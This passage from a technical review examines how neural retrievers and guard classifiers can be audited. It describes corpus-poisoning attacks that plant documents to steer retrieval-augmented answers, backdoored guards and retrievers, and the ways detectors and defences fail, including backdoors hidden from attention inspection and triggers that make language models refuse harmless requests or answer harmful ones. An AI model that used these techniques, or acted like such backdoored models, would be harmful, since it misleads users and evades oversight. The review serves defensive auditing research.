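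The four heads had a large effect on the top 10% of documents for each query and almost none on the bottom 10%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads amplify existing relevance but don't create it. They suggest that this may also be why they found no important heads in a second experiment, which replaced query words with filler.

*Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (van Marken and Petcu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for the second experiment. It reports that only about 10% of the documents contained the chosen word, so most pairs consisted of two identical texts. This might also explain the difference between top and bottom documents. If low-ranked documents seldom contain the added word already, a head that detects duplicates usually has nothing to detect in them.

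Van Marken and Petcu also found that the original code put the filler word in a different place than the paper described. After they corrected this, L3H8 no longer appeared among the important heads, leaving three instead of four. A second reproduction, *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025), found all four again. It used the dataset the original team had prepared, so the misplaced filler may have affected its result too.

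In both reproductions, the heads' role depends on where the extra word is. When van Marken and Petcu put it at the start of the document, the same three heads lowered the score. Savolainen and colleagues also tested the word at the start and measured effects close to zero for most heads, with the lowest values for three of the original four. An auditor who tested only words added at the end would misjudge how TAS-B handles words added at the start.

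The choice of queries probably also matters. Chen and colleagues kept only the 1.5% of queries with the largest effects, so the heads they found may explain unusually strong cases better than typical ones. When Parry and colleagues patched a bi-encoder on 1,000 texts from two standard test collections, no single head responded strongly to an added query word. In a cross-encoder, several heads responded consistently, most of them in the final layers.

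TAS-B satisfies TFC1 less reliably as a word is repeated more often. The score fell for about 8% of documents when van Marken and Petcu increased the number of added copies from one to two, and for 39% when they increased it from ten to eleven. They then patched the remaining pairs and found two heads, L1H0 and L1H9, that lowered the score, with an effect that grew over the first five repetitions. They interpret this as a mechanism for TFC2.

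However, the effect is measured relative to the gap between the two versions, which shrinks with each repetition. A fixed change of 0.1 is 10% of a gap of 1.0 but 50% of a gap of 0.2, so the heads' influence could appear to grow without changing. The patching also left out all pairs in which the score fell, which an auditor looking for faults would most want to explain.

### A BM25-like circuit in a cross-encoder

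In a cross-encoder, heads can compare the query and the document directly. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, used path patching to trace this comparison through a 12-layer MiniLM model trained on MS MARCO. They worked backwards from the relevance score and found a circuit with four parts:

| Part | Location | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | Input | Stores how rare each word is (IDF) |
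| 13 matching heads | Layers 0–8 | Measure how well each query word matches words in the document |
| 2 query heads | L8H10, L9H11 | Spread the match information of rare query words to the other query words |
| 4 scoring heads | L10H1, L10H4, L10H7, L10H10 | Collect the results at the classification token |

The matching heads respond most strongly to exact repeats of a query word and more weakly to related words. For most of them, the first occurrence of a query word in the document raises attention sharply and later occurrences add little, as in BM25. The scoring heads attend to different query words depending on rarity, with L10H1 attending mostly to the rarest word and L10H10 mostly to common ones.

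Causal evidence supports several of these parts. When Lu and colleagues replaced the matching heads' outputs with their averages, the mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. They also found that the strongest pattern in the embedding matrix has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF. Changing a word's value in this pattern to make the word count as rarer raised the score of a document containing only that word, and the opposite change lowered it, although the trend reversed slightly at some settings.

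To test the whole account, they predicted the model's score from a weighted sum over the query words:

score ≈ Σᵢ [ aᵢ · r(i) + bᵢ · M(i,d) + cᵢ · r(i) · M(i,d) ]

Here r(i) is the rarity of word i according to the embedding matrix, and M(i,d) is the total attention from word i to the document in the matching heads. The third term corresponds to BM25's product of IDF and word count. A separate regression fits the weights for each query length.

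The reconstruction predicts the model's scores much better than BM25, which relies on word matching. On held-out MS MARCO examples with short queries, its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's actual scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25. On 278,194 query-document pairs from 12 other datasets, the median correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25 and almost zero for random inputs.

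But a correlation of 0.84 accounts for only about 71% of the variation in scores. The reconstruction also ranked documents less well. It averaged 0.451 on NDCG@10, compared with 0.510 for the cross-encoder and 0.527 for BM25. NDCG@10 measures ranking quality and gives most weight to the top places. Lu and colleagues did not analyse the MLP blocks, and suggest that these, the model's non-linearity or knowledge from its original training could explain the remaining variation. An attacker's document might get its high score from the part that the reconstruction omits.

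### A useless document above a relevant one

Word matching is a sensible basis for ranking, but a document can match a query without answering it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that dense retrievers, which compare learned vectors, are biased towards short documents, documents with the match near the beginning, and documents that repeat the query's literal wording. The paper measures each bias by comparing the scores of two documents for the same query. According to its title, these biases outrank factual evidence.

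The work on TAS-B suggests where two of these biases might come from. The duplicate heads raise a document's score when it repeats wording. Chen and colleagues also found that an added word counted for less the closer it was to the end of the document. They suspect this comes from the training data, in which each text begins with its title. The evidence on length is less clear, since Savolainen and colleagues had to double a document's length with irrelevant words before its score fell consistently.

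Take the employee who asks how to claim travel costs. The relevant document is "Send your receipts to finance to get back what you spent on a trip", which shares no important word with the query. The useless document is "Travel costs rose last year. Travel costs may rise again." Suppose a bi-encoder gives the relevant document a score of 6.0 and the useless one 6.8. For patching, the auditor writes a second version of the useless document in which "Office rents" replaces the second "Travel costs". The results might look like this:

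| Run on the useless document | Score | Rank against the relevant document (6.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original with repeated words | 6.8 | Above |
| Version without the repetition | 5.2 | Below |
| No repetition, duplicate head restored | 6.4 | Above |
| No repetition, another head restored | 5.3 | Below |
| Repeated words, duplicate head taken from the other version | 5.6 | Below |

In this invented example, the duplicate head recovers (6.4 − 5.2) / (6.8 − 5.2) = 75% of the effect, and the other head recovers 6%. The last row matters most to the auditor because it shows that changing the duplicate head alone puts the two documents in the right order.

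Patching does not show that the head is faulty. A good guide to travel costs would also repeat the phrase, and the head would raise its score too. Because the head is in the document encoder, it has no access to the query and can't distinguish useful repetition from useless repetition. Removing the head would correct this ranking but might worsen others, so the auditor would first have to measure ranking quality over many queries with and without it.

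Savolainen and colleagues suggest supplementing patching with sparse autoencoders. These would suit a bi-encoder well because its score is a dot product. If an autoencoder re-expresses a document's vector as a sum of features, the score splits in the same way:

f(q) · g(d) ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ · (f(q) · vⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the activation of feature j in the document, and vⱼ is the feature's direction. If a feature for business travel has an activation of 2.0 and its direction has a dot product of 1.5 with the query, it adds 3.0 to the score. The auditor could calculate these contributions for millions of stored documents without rerunning the retriever. They would indicate which features put a document at the top of the ranking, but not which heads or MLP blocks produced those features. Another option is to use a retriever such as SPLADE, whose vectors are sparse by design.

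### Planted documents

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds documents to a collection so that the retriever returns them. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) measured how well this can work with an attack called GASLITE, which uses a copy of the retriever's weights to optimise the planted text. The attacker can add passages but can't read the rest of the collection or change the model.

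They tested nine retrievers, including versions of MiniLM, E5, MPNet and Contriever, on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. The results depend strongly on how much the attacker knows about the queries:

| Attacker's target | Planted passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | First place for every query tested, on all nine retrievers |
| Unseen queries about one subject | 10 | Top ten for more than half of the queries on six of the nine |
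| Unseen queries about anything | 100 | Top ten for 5–20% of the queries on most retrievers |

The middle row is the most realistic for an attacker who wants to influence what people read about a company or a politician. Its ten passages make up about one in 880,000 of the passages in the collection. With ten, the attack also reached the top hundred results for nearly all queries on every retriever, which matters if a cross-encoder then re-ranks those results. Embedding models built on newer designs, including one based on ModernBERT and one based on the decoder Qwen3, were about as vulnerable in the cases tested.

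A highly ranked passage does not always affect the final answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten of their passages to the text of the Harry Potter books in an open-source chat application and asked it 20 questions. A planted passage was among the three retrieved texts for 65% of the questions, and the answer portrayed the character negatively for 35%.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attack makes the system give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The attacker has no access to the victim's retriever and plants ten documents for each target question. With Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers, the attack succeeded on 61% of HotpotQA questions, 32% of Natural Questions and 25% of MS MARCO questions, averaged over seven defences. These figures are for Contriever, a retriever that Ben-Tov and Sharif found unusually easy to attack. On HotpotQA, the average was 51%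 with a Qwen3 retriever and 41% with an OpenAI one.

Llama might have given some of these wrong answers without the attack. When a filter caught older attacks by detecting the question copied into their documents, Llama still gave the attacker's answer to about 5–12% of questions. If that is roughly the rate without any attack, this attack is less effective than the results suggest, especially on MS MARCO.

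### Whether the circuits explain these attacks

The known circuits explain only part of retrievers' vulnerability. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on unseen queries about one subject, filling a passage with likely queries failed on every retriever except Contriever. It should have worked well if word matching were the main weakness. Van Marken and Petcu's finding that TAS-B often lowers the score after many repetitions also suggests that word matching is not the main weakness, although TAS-B was not among the nine retrievers Ben-Tov and Sharif tested.

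Ben-Tov and Sharif found two properties of the output vectors that correlated with successful attacks, but left the causes to later work. The first is the use of the dot product, which rewards long vectors, so a planted passage with a very long vector can rank highly for many queries to which it is only loosely related. The second is that some models, such as E5, give even random pairs of texts similar vectors, so one planted vector can be close to many queries.

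An auditor can measure both properties from stored vectors without tracing a circuit. But these measurements don't explain why attacks could produce much longer vectors in Contriever than in a version of MPNet that also uses the dot product. Circuit analysis might explain this, because a document's vector is approximately a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLP blocks. An auditor could compare planted and ordinary passages to find the components that add most of the extra length, then check whether suppressing them harms normal ranking.

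If a re-ranker scores documents mostly by matching the query's words, as the cross-encoder circuit suggests, it should be a poor defence against planted documents that contain the query. Later results fit this prediction. In the CamoDocs tests on HotpotQA with Llama, re-ranking with a cross-encoder was the least effective of the seven defences against all three older attacks, whose documents contain the query. One of these attacks still succeeded on 80.5% of questions with re-ranking in place. Jung and colleagues also explain this by saying that including the query makes a document seem more relevant. However, they tested the defence without using the circuit, and anyone could have made the same prediction after trying a few documents on a re-ranker.

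None of the circuit studies repaired a weakness. Chen and colleagues propose using their method to assess attacks and edit models, and Parry and colleagues suggest an intervention to stop bi-encoders from penalising important words. Lu and colleagues came closest by changing the weight of a single word. A company could lower the weight of a word that planted documents exploit, but honest documents containing that word would also score lower. The edit has been shown to work only on artificial documents that repeat one word, so its effect on real rankings is unknown.

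### Corpus controls, filters and hybrid search

The most direct remedy is to control who can add documents. The only access GASLITE needs to the company's systems is the ability to insert text, so it fails if only the finance department can publish travel rules. This protection works regardless of the retriever's weaknesses, but it doesn't stop a legitimate document from ranking too high or protect against tampered retriever weights. It also doesn't suit an assistant that has to search the web or a person's email.

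If a system must accept documents from outsiders, it can limit how many from each source appear in the results. RobustRAG, one defence in the CamoDocs study, assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are malicious, and the ten planted documents per question broke this assumption. A limit of one document per author would make the assumption harder to break, although an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

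Filters try to identify planted documents by their properties and remove them. The table gives the share of HotpotQA questions on which the attacker still succeeded against Contriever and Llama. PoisonedRAG, an older attack, puts the question into its documents.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that contain the question | 7.6% | 75.2% |
| Remove documents with unusual vectors | 61.6% | 76.1% |
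| Language model as a filter | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Re-rank with a cross-encoder | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| TrustRAG | 8.2% | 29.1% |

The first filter works very well against the attack it suits but doesn't stop the other. TrustRAG, which removes tight clusters of similar documents and documents that conflict with what the language model learned in training, did best overall. But on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events, it removed 91% of the retrieved documents even when there was no attack. Accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% without any retrieval. TrustRAG might reduce accuracy similarly on questions about a company's internal rules, which a language model also can't have learned in advance.

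Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a filter for improbable text and a filter for unusually long vectors both caught the original GASLITE passages. Attacks adapted to the text filter kept most of their success. An attack adapted to the vector-length filter reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries on a Contriever model, although Contriever models were otherwise the easiest to attack. The vector-length filter is therefore worth using for retrievers that use the dot product, but it can't help those that use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

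Hybrid search combines the retriever's ranking with BM25's. A common way to do this gives each document the score

1 / (60 + rank in the retriever) + 1 / (60 + rank in BM25)

A planted document that ranks first in the retriever but doesn't appear in BM25's results scores 1/61 ≈ 0.0164. A relevant document that ranks twentieth in both lists scores 2/80 = 0.025 and outranks it, as does any document in the top 60 of both. Hybrid search should therefore help against planted text that exploits the vectors but shares few words with the query.

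Hybrid search should help much less against documents that contain the query, because BM25 also scores them highly. CamoDocs avoids copying the question, but its documents discuss the same subject and probably share the question's rarer words. The employee's relevant document about receipts and trips would also score poorly under BM25, since it contains neither "travel" nor "costs". Before relying on hybrid search, a company should test it on its own documents and with attacks adapted to both rankings.

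## Backdoors in guards and retrievers

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A backdoored guard might label any text containing the trigger as safe, and a backdoored retriever might rank the attacker's documents first for any query containing it. Both models work normally on other inputs.

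A shortcut can do the same damage as a backdoor, but it arises by accident from the training data. An attacker has to discover a shortcut, whereas the person who plants a backdoor knows the trigger from the start. Corpus poisoning leaves the model's weights untouched, so a company can end the attack by deleting the planted documents. To remove a backdoor, it has to repair or replace the model.

### Downloaded checkpoints

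Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, describe how a backdoor can reach a company that takes ordinary care. Developers commonly build on checkpoints (files of trained weights) from public sites such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can publish a backdoored retriever as an improved model.

Several groups may also contribute to one checkpoint. One trains the base encoder, another fine-tunes it into a guard, and a third converts the guard to a smaller format, as HikmaAI did with Protect AI's detector. Any of them could plant a backdoor, and so could anyone able to tamper with their training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

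Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at detecting backdoors. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained clean and backdoored BERT models to classify reviews as positive or negative. On normal reviews from four datasets, the two groups' average accuracy differed by at most 0.64 points. When the trigger was added, the backdoored models misclassified 97–100% of the reviews. A guard with such a backdoor would miss nearly every attack that contained the trigger, even if its recall on ordinary tests was high.

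Li and colleagues backdoored a retriever and planted vulnerable code amounting to 0.05% of the code collection it searched. The retriever placed this code in its top five results for 51% of the targeted queries, and GPT-4o then wrote vulnerable code in more than 40% of the targeted cases. Performance on other queries hardly changed. The attack needed both the backdoor and the planted code, so strict control over who can add to the collection would have stopped it.

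### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it from the model, a method called trigger inversion. The auditor takes texts that the model labels correctly and searches for a short addition that pushes nearly all of them to the same wrong label. For a guard, the search uses n attacks x(i) that the guard flags and looks for the addition t that most lowers the average logit difference m:

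minimise over t: (1/n) · Σᵢ m(x(i) + t)

If t is a single token, a program can try the whole vocabulary. Longer triggers have too many combinations, so the search has to follow the model's gradients. But gradients describe small changes, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Reese and colleagues describe a method called DBS that gets around this by inserting a weighted mix of all the token vectors in the vocabulary:

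e = Σⱼ w(j) · e(j), with w(j) = exp(a(j)/T) / Σₖ exp(a(k)/T)

Here e(j) is the vector of token j, and the search adjusts the numbers a(j). The temperature T controls how evenly the weights are spread. With only two tokens, whose a-values are 2 and 1, the weights at T = 1 are 0.73 and 0.27, so the inserted vector is a blend that no real text could contain. At T = 0.1 the first token has a weight of 0.99995, and the result is practically a real token. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on tokens that work poorly, so DBS starts with blends and lowers the temperature as the search converges.

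PICCOLO, another method from the same programme, produces a list of likely trigger words instead of trying to recover the exact trigger. It then checks whether the classifier's verdict depends unusually strongly on any of these words by examining how the encoder's output vector represents the word and whether the classification head uses that information.

Both methods can succeed where random testing would almost certainly fail, because they don't have to guess the full trigger. But they depend on the model reacting to something close to the trigger. Reese and colleagues add that inversion assumes a small and consistent trigger, takes a lot of computing power, and can fail when several triggers lead to the same label or when the trigger resembles ordinary text.

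### Error rates in the TrojAI programme

The best evidence on how well such methods work comes from TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran from 2020. In each round, research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The evaluators mainly measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. The table shows the results of trigger inversion and related methods in the text rounds.

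| Round | Purdue team | Indiana team | SRI team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Summary round, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.92 means the detector ranked 8% of the pairs wrongly. The perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence about encoders, because the two winning methods exploit the way a decoder generates its answer one token at a time, and an encoder guard doesn't generate an answer.

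The March 2021 results also need a caveat because, according to Lyu and colleagues, the evaluators' original code for that round put the backdoor only in the classifier on top of the encoder. A small classifier is much easier to search than 12 layers of attention heads.

Few downloaded checkpoints are likely to have backdoors, so most of a backdoor detector's alarms would be false, as with guards that screen for rare attacks. If 10 of 10,000 checkpoints have a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones would raise 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

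The detectors may also do worse outside the competition. Reese and colleagues found that many were robust to changes in architecture and source data but very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and that teams had tuned them to each round. When backdoors worked only some of the time, most detectors did only slightly worse on question-answering models, including RoBERTa encoders, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. But on 12 language models, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 did worse, in one case little better than guessing.

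No round involved a retriever, which has no label to flip, so inversion would need a different target. An auditor would have to search for words that pull many unrelated queries towards the same few documents, without knowing which documents the attacker wants retrieved. If the attacker hasn't added those documents to the collection yet, the search would have to cover all possible document vectors.

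### Telling a planted trigger from a natural one

Many false alarms in backdoor detection come from real faults. Clean models often contain what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, shortcuts strong enough that a short addition to the text flips the classification of most inputs. An inversion program would probably find several of these in the first Prompt Guard if it were run on NotInject, the test set of harmless prompts with suspicious words. An attacker can exploit such a weakness whether or not it was planted, so the difference may not matter to the company using the guard, except when it decides whether to trust the supplier's other models.

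A method called Ex-Ray separates the two with what is in effect activation patching. It was built for image classifiers, but the logic carries over to a guard:

1. Take ordinary safe and unsafe texts. Find the smallest set of neurons such that swapping their activations between the two kinds of text also swaps the labels. These neurons carry the normal difference between safe and unsafe.
2. Take unsafe texts with and without the suspected trigger, and find the neurons that account for the trigger's effect in the same way.
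3. Compare the two sets. If they largely overlap, the trigger works by imitating ordinary safe text and is probably natural. If they don't, the trigger reaches the label by a separate route, which suggests that someone planted it.

Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%, another by 25%, and a third by 2–15%. Ex-Ray is the clearest case among the methods in the TrojAI report of internal analysis improving on a search that looks only for label flips. However, it starts from a candidate trigger that another method has to supply.

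### Statistics of weights and activations

Weight analysis detects backdoors without searching for a trigger. It compares statistics of a suspect model's weights with those of many models known to be clean or backdoored. It needs no inputs and works best on small models, so it should suit encoders. The reference models are hard to get, however. TrojAI's evaluators supplied them for every round, but an auditor of a DeBERTa guard would have to train dozens of similar guards with and without backdoors, and could only guess which kinds of backdoor to include.

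Activation statistics can serve as an alarm while the model is running. The operator records the model's activations on clean texts and slight variations of them, then rejects any new input whose activations fall well outside that range. This would catch the trigger when an attacker uses it, even if the operator didn't know it beforehand. But unusual inputs are common, and rejecting them all brings back the false-alarm problem. Li and colleagues also report that the poisoned samples for their retriever evaded existing detectors, including some that analyse internal representations.

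Linear probes did well on TrojAI's language models, but all of them needed training texts that contained the real trigger. For each backdoor in 40 models, researchers trained probes to distinguish activations with the backdoor active from activations without it. The median AUC at the best layer was 0.993.

### Attention in backdoored BERT models

Lyu and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of what a backdoor does inside an encoder. They looked for attention heads that focus on one token, meaning that most positions in the text give that token their highest weight. In the notation used for attention earlier, a head focuses on position t if

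(number of positions i for which A(i,j) is largest at j = t) / n > α

where n is the length of the text and α is a threshold. Clean and backdoored models both have such heads. Many focus on separators such as full stops or the special classification marker, and others focus on emotional words such as "brilliant".

When a text contained the trigger, some of these heads in the backdoored models switched their focus to it, regardless of the rest of the text. On film reviews from IMDB, 86% of the backdoored models had at least one separator head that switched, compared with 1% of the clean models. For heads that focus on emotional words, the figures were 79% and 10%. Most of the heads that switched were in the last three layers.

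To find out whether these heads cause the misclassification, Lyu and colleagues removed them. Accuracy on texts with the trigger rose by 22 to 32 points, depending on the dataset. But it had started near zero, so it ended at only about 22–34%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels. The gain could therefore come from general damage to the classifier, and the same doubt applies to the repaired heads in Llama Guard 2. Removing an equal number of other heads would help show whether it does.

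AttenTD detects backdoored models without being given the trigger. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a set of clean reviews and keeps the words that flip the model's prediction on at least 90% of them, then builds phrases from the most suspicious words. If any of these words or phrases also makes attention heads switch focus, AttenTD classifies the model as backdoored. It classified 94–97% of the models correctly, while the best competing method reached 60–73%.

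The word list explains much of this success. The researchers also chose their word and phrase triggers from neutral words, apparently in the same lexicon, so the search was likely to find the real trigger or part of it. A real attacker could choose a trigger that is not on any list. The first stage is also purely behavioural. With 100 reviews, it takes about 550,000 runs, or 37 minutes at the encoder speed that Jeon and colleagues measured. If a neutral word flips the label of 90% of texts, the model has a serious fault regardless of what its attention heads do. Attention can help determine whether the word is a planted trigger, as in Ex-Ray.

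Lyu and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows their method might evade it. A year later, *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) reported backdoored BERT models whose attention looked normal on clean texts, so an inspector without the trigger found nothing unusual.

### Backdoor circuits in language models

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, went further and looked for complete backdoor circuits. They planted three kinds of backdoor in two eight-billion-parameter decoders, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to make the models refuse harmless requests, answer harmful ones, or misclassify news articles. They then trained on-off switches for the models' neurons to separate those the backdoor depends on from those normal behaviour depends on, and removed the backdoor neurons.

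The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after the removal. "New data" means texts from a different dataset than the one used to find the circuit.

| Backdoor | Llama, same data | Llama, new data | Qwen, same data | Qwen, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Harmful answers | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
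| Misclassification | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

Removing at most 0.42% of the neurons was enough for this. General ability held up well, though not quite as well as the paper's summary claims. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the score on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 72.0%, and the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. The misclassification backdoor most resembles one in a guard, and it was the hardest to remove in Llama, where nearly a third of the triggered articles in the new dataset still got the wrong label.

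SafeSeek needed the trigger because it trains its switches by comparing the model's behaviour on the same texts with and without the trigger. Yu and colleagues show that someone who knows about a backdoor can locate and mostly disable it, which is useful after an incident but doesn't help an auditor determine whether a new checkpoint has one.

The refusal backdoor in Llama appears to share components with the model's general abilities, although Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoor circuits are separate from them. In their experiments, the circuit that reproduces the backdoor on its own contains about 1.7% of the model's components, but removing 0.42% of the model's components was enough to disable the backdoor. At least three quarters of the circuit therefore remained in the repaired model, where it presumably supports ordinary behavior. An auditor looking for a cluster of otherwise idle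 neurons would miss most of this circuit.

The closest experiment on an encoder had a negative result. Reese and colleagues describe a test on two RoBERTa question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers. They reasoned that if the autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor, adding the real trigger to a text would change the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. The features differed in several layers, but harmless texts produced the same kind of difference, so the researchers could not attribute any feature to the backdoor.

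They failed even though they knew the trigger. The test recorded features only at neutral words such as years and city names, so it would have missed a feature active only at the trigger's own position. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect an autoencoder's list of features to reveal an unknown backdoor.

### Backdoors that no feasible test detects

Better methods might improve on these results, but cryptography sets a limit on what any method can promise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Written out, every test D that runs in a feasible time must satisfy

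| Pr[D flags the backdoored model] − Pr[D flags the clean model] | ≈ 0

A detector that flags 97% of backdoored models and 3% of clean ones has a difference of 0.94 between the two rates. With an undetectable backdoor, this difference is so close to zero that the detector is practically no better than guessing.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the meaning of "undetectable" depends on whether the auditor has black-box or white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any model a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding an input that activates the backdoor without the key would amount to forging a signature, and much of internet security relies on the assumption that this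 is infeasible.

This result also applies to transformers, and it is the strongest argument for Premise 2 because it rules out even the cleverest adaptive querying. It is also a good argument for inspecting the model's internals. According to TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022), an engineer who examined the model's architecture closely would see the added signature mechanism. Seeing it would not require circuit tracing. But a checkpoint that runs on the standard BERT code contains only the usual layers, so an attacker would have to build the signature check out of ordinary attention heads and MLP blocks, where it might be much harder to recognise.

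Goldwasser and colleagues prove that undetectable backdoors are also possible with white-box access, even if the auditor has the training data too, but only for certain simple models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) sets out the restriction: the proof covers networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. The attacker hides a pattern in those random numbers, and the proof assumes that certain problems of finding such patterns are infeasible. (Their names are Sparse PCA and continuous learning with errors.)

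The 2022 proof doesn't cover a fine-tuned BERT, which has many layers and trained weights that no simple formula describes. The proof relies on comparing backdoored weights with a known distribution of clean weights, and a fine-tuned BERT has no such known distribution. The proof therefore leaves open whether auditors can find every backdoor in a trained transformer.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to networks trained by any method, including language models, provided that the developer obfuscates the model after training. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it still works but reveals nothing useful about how. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which remains impractical according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. The backdoor is also guaranteed to be undetectable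 only in comparison with other obfuscated models. A company could therefore avoid the problem by refusing to use an obfuscated guard, since an honest supplier of a free encoder has little reason to obfuscate it.

### Searching without the trigger

Finding backdoors in trained encoders is difficult in practice, but it has not been proven impossible. Activation patching requires an input that produces the backdoored behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such input. The backdoored model gives the right answers on the texts the auditor has, so patching between them reveals the circuits for ordinary classification.

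Ablation doesn't need a pair, so an auditor could use it to flag heads whose removal changes nothing on clean texts, since these may respond only to a trigger. This search would produce many false positives, because clean encoders also have many heads that they can do without. It could also miss heads that the backdoor uses, since the SafeSeek figures suggest that a backdoor shares most of its components with normal processing.

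Circuit analysis alone therefore can't be relied on to find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, and Premise 3 fails for this kind of fault. Weight analysis can flag a suspect model without the trigger, but it doesn't identify the input that activates the backdoor, which patching requires. Trigger inversion and AttenTD instead search for words that flip labels. Once a search finds a candidate, the auditor can use patching to investigate what the label flips don't show, including whether the trigger was probably planted, which components carry it, and whether a repair has disabled those components or only weakened the one trigger the auditor found.

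### Provenance and retraining

A company can lower the risk of a backdoor without having to detect one by checking a checkpoint's provenance, which means finding out who trained it, on what data, and whether the downloaded file is the one they released. The file is easy to check if the developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A compressed copy from a third party won't match the original's hash, so a company that wants a smaller model should download the original and compress it itself.

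A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the file after its release. It doesn't protect against a dishonest developer, or an honest one who trained on data that someone else had poisoned. A company worried about this can train its own guard, which is realistic for a small encoder. For example, Li and Liu published the data and code for InjecGuard. The company would still depend on the DeBERTa base model and the public training texts, but it would no longer depend on another developer to train the guard.

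Developers can retrain a model to try to remove a backdoor it may contain. The simplest way is to fine-tune it further on trusted data. SEAM, a more drastic method from TrojAI, does not require knowing the trigger. It first trains the model on clean texts with random labels until the model loses both its ability to do the task and the backdoor, then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labelled texts. If inversion has found a trigger, developers can also train the model to ignore it. Doing this with triggers found by DBS lowered the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

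Reese and colleagues nevertheless regard complete removal as an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. Without the trigger, they can't test whether the backdoor still works. A developer can get indirect evidence by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the guard, retraining the copy in the same way, and testing whether the known trigger still has an effect. If it does, the retraining method is too weak. Even if it doesn't, the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove than the planted one and could survive the same retraining.

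Checking where a checkpoint came from is the better first step for most companies, since it takes little effort and deals with tampered copies completely. Retraining makes sense when the checkpoint's origin is doubtful and no replacement exists. Retraining a retriever takes more work than retraining a guard because it changes the vectors the retriever produces, so the company has to encode its whole document collection again.

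## Whether circuit analysis finds more than cheaper inspection

Premise 4 is that circuit analysis finds more faults in guards and retrievers than inspection that takes less effort. To test this directly, researchers could give similar auditors the same faulty encoders but different tools, then count the faults they find. No one appears to have published such a comparison, so the available evidence comes from what each method requires and from experiments on other kinds of models.

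### The alternatives and their costs

Input attribution gives each token in a text a score for how much it contributed to the verdict. Integrated gradients, a common version, compares the text with an uninformative baseline, such as a row of blanks:

attribution(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) · (average gradient of m at token i between b and x)

Here x(i) and b(i) are the vectors of token i in the text and in the baseline, and m is the guard's logit difference. EAP-IG does the same calculation for the edges of a circuit.

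A linear probe needs labels for the property it detects, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features that no one has labelled. Certified robustness is a proof that no change of a specified kind can alter a verdict.

The compute figures below are rough estimates for a model of about 100 million parameters. They assume Jeon and colleagues' speed of 245 texts per second.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Faults it can find |
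|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Gradients (some versions need only outputs) | About 1 second per text | Words behind an error the auditor already has |
| Linear probe | Activations | Under a minute for 10,000 texts | Unwanted information that the auditor can label |
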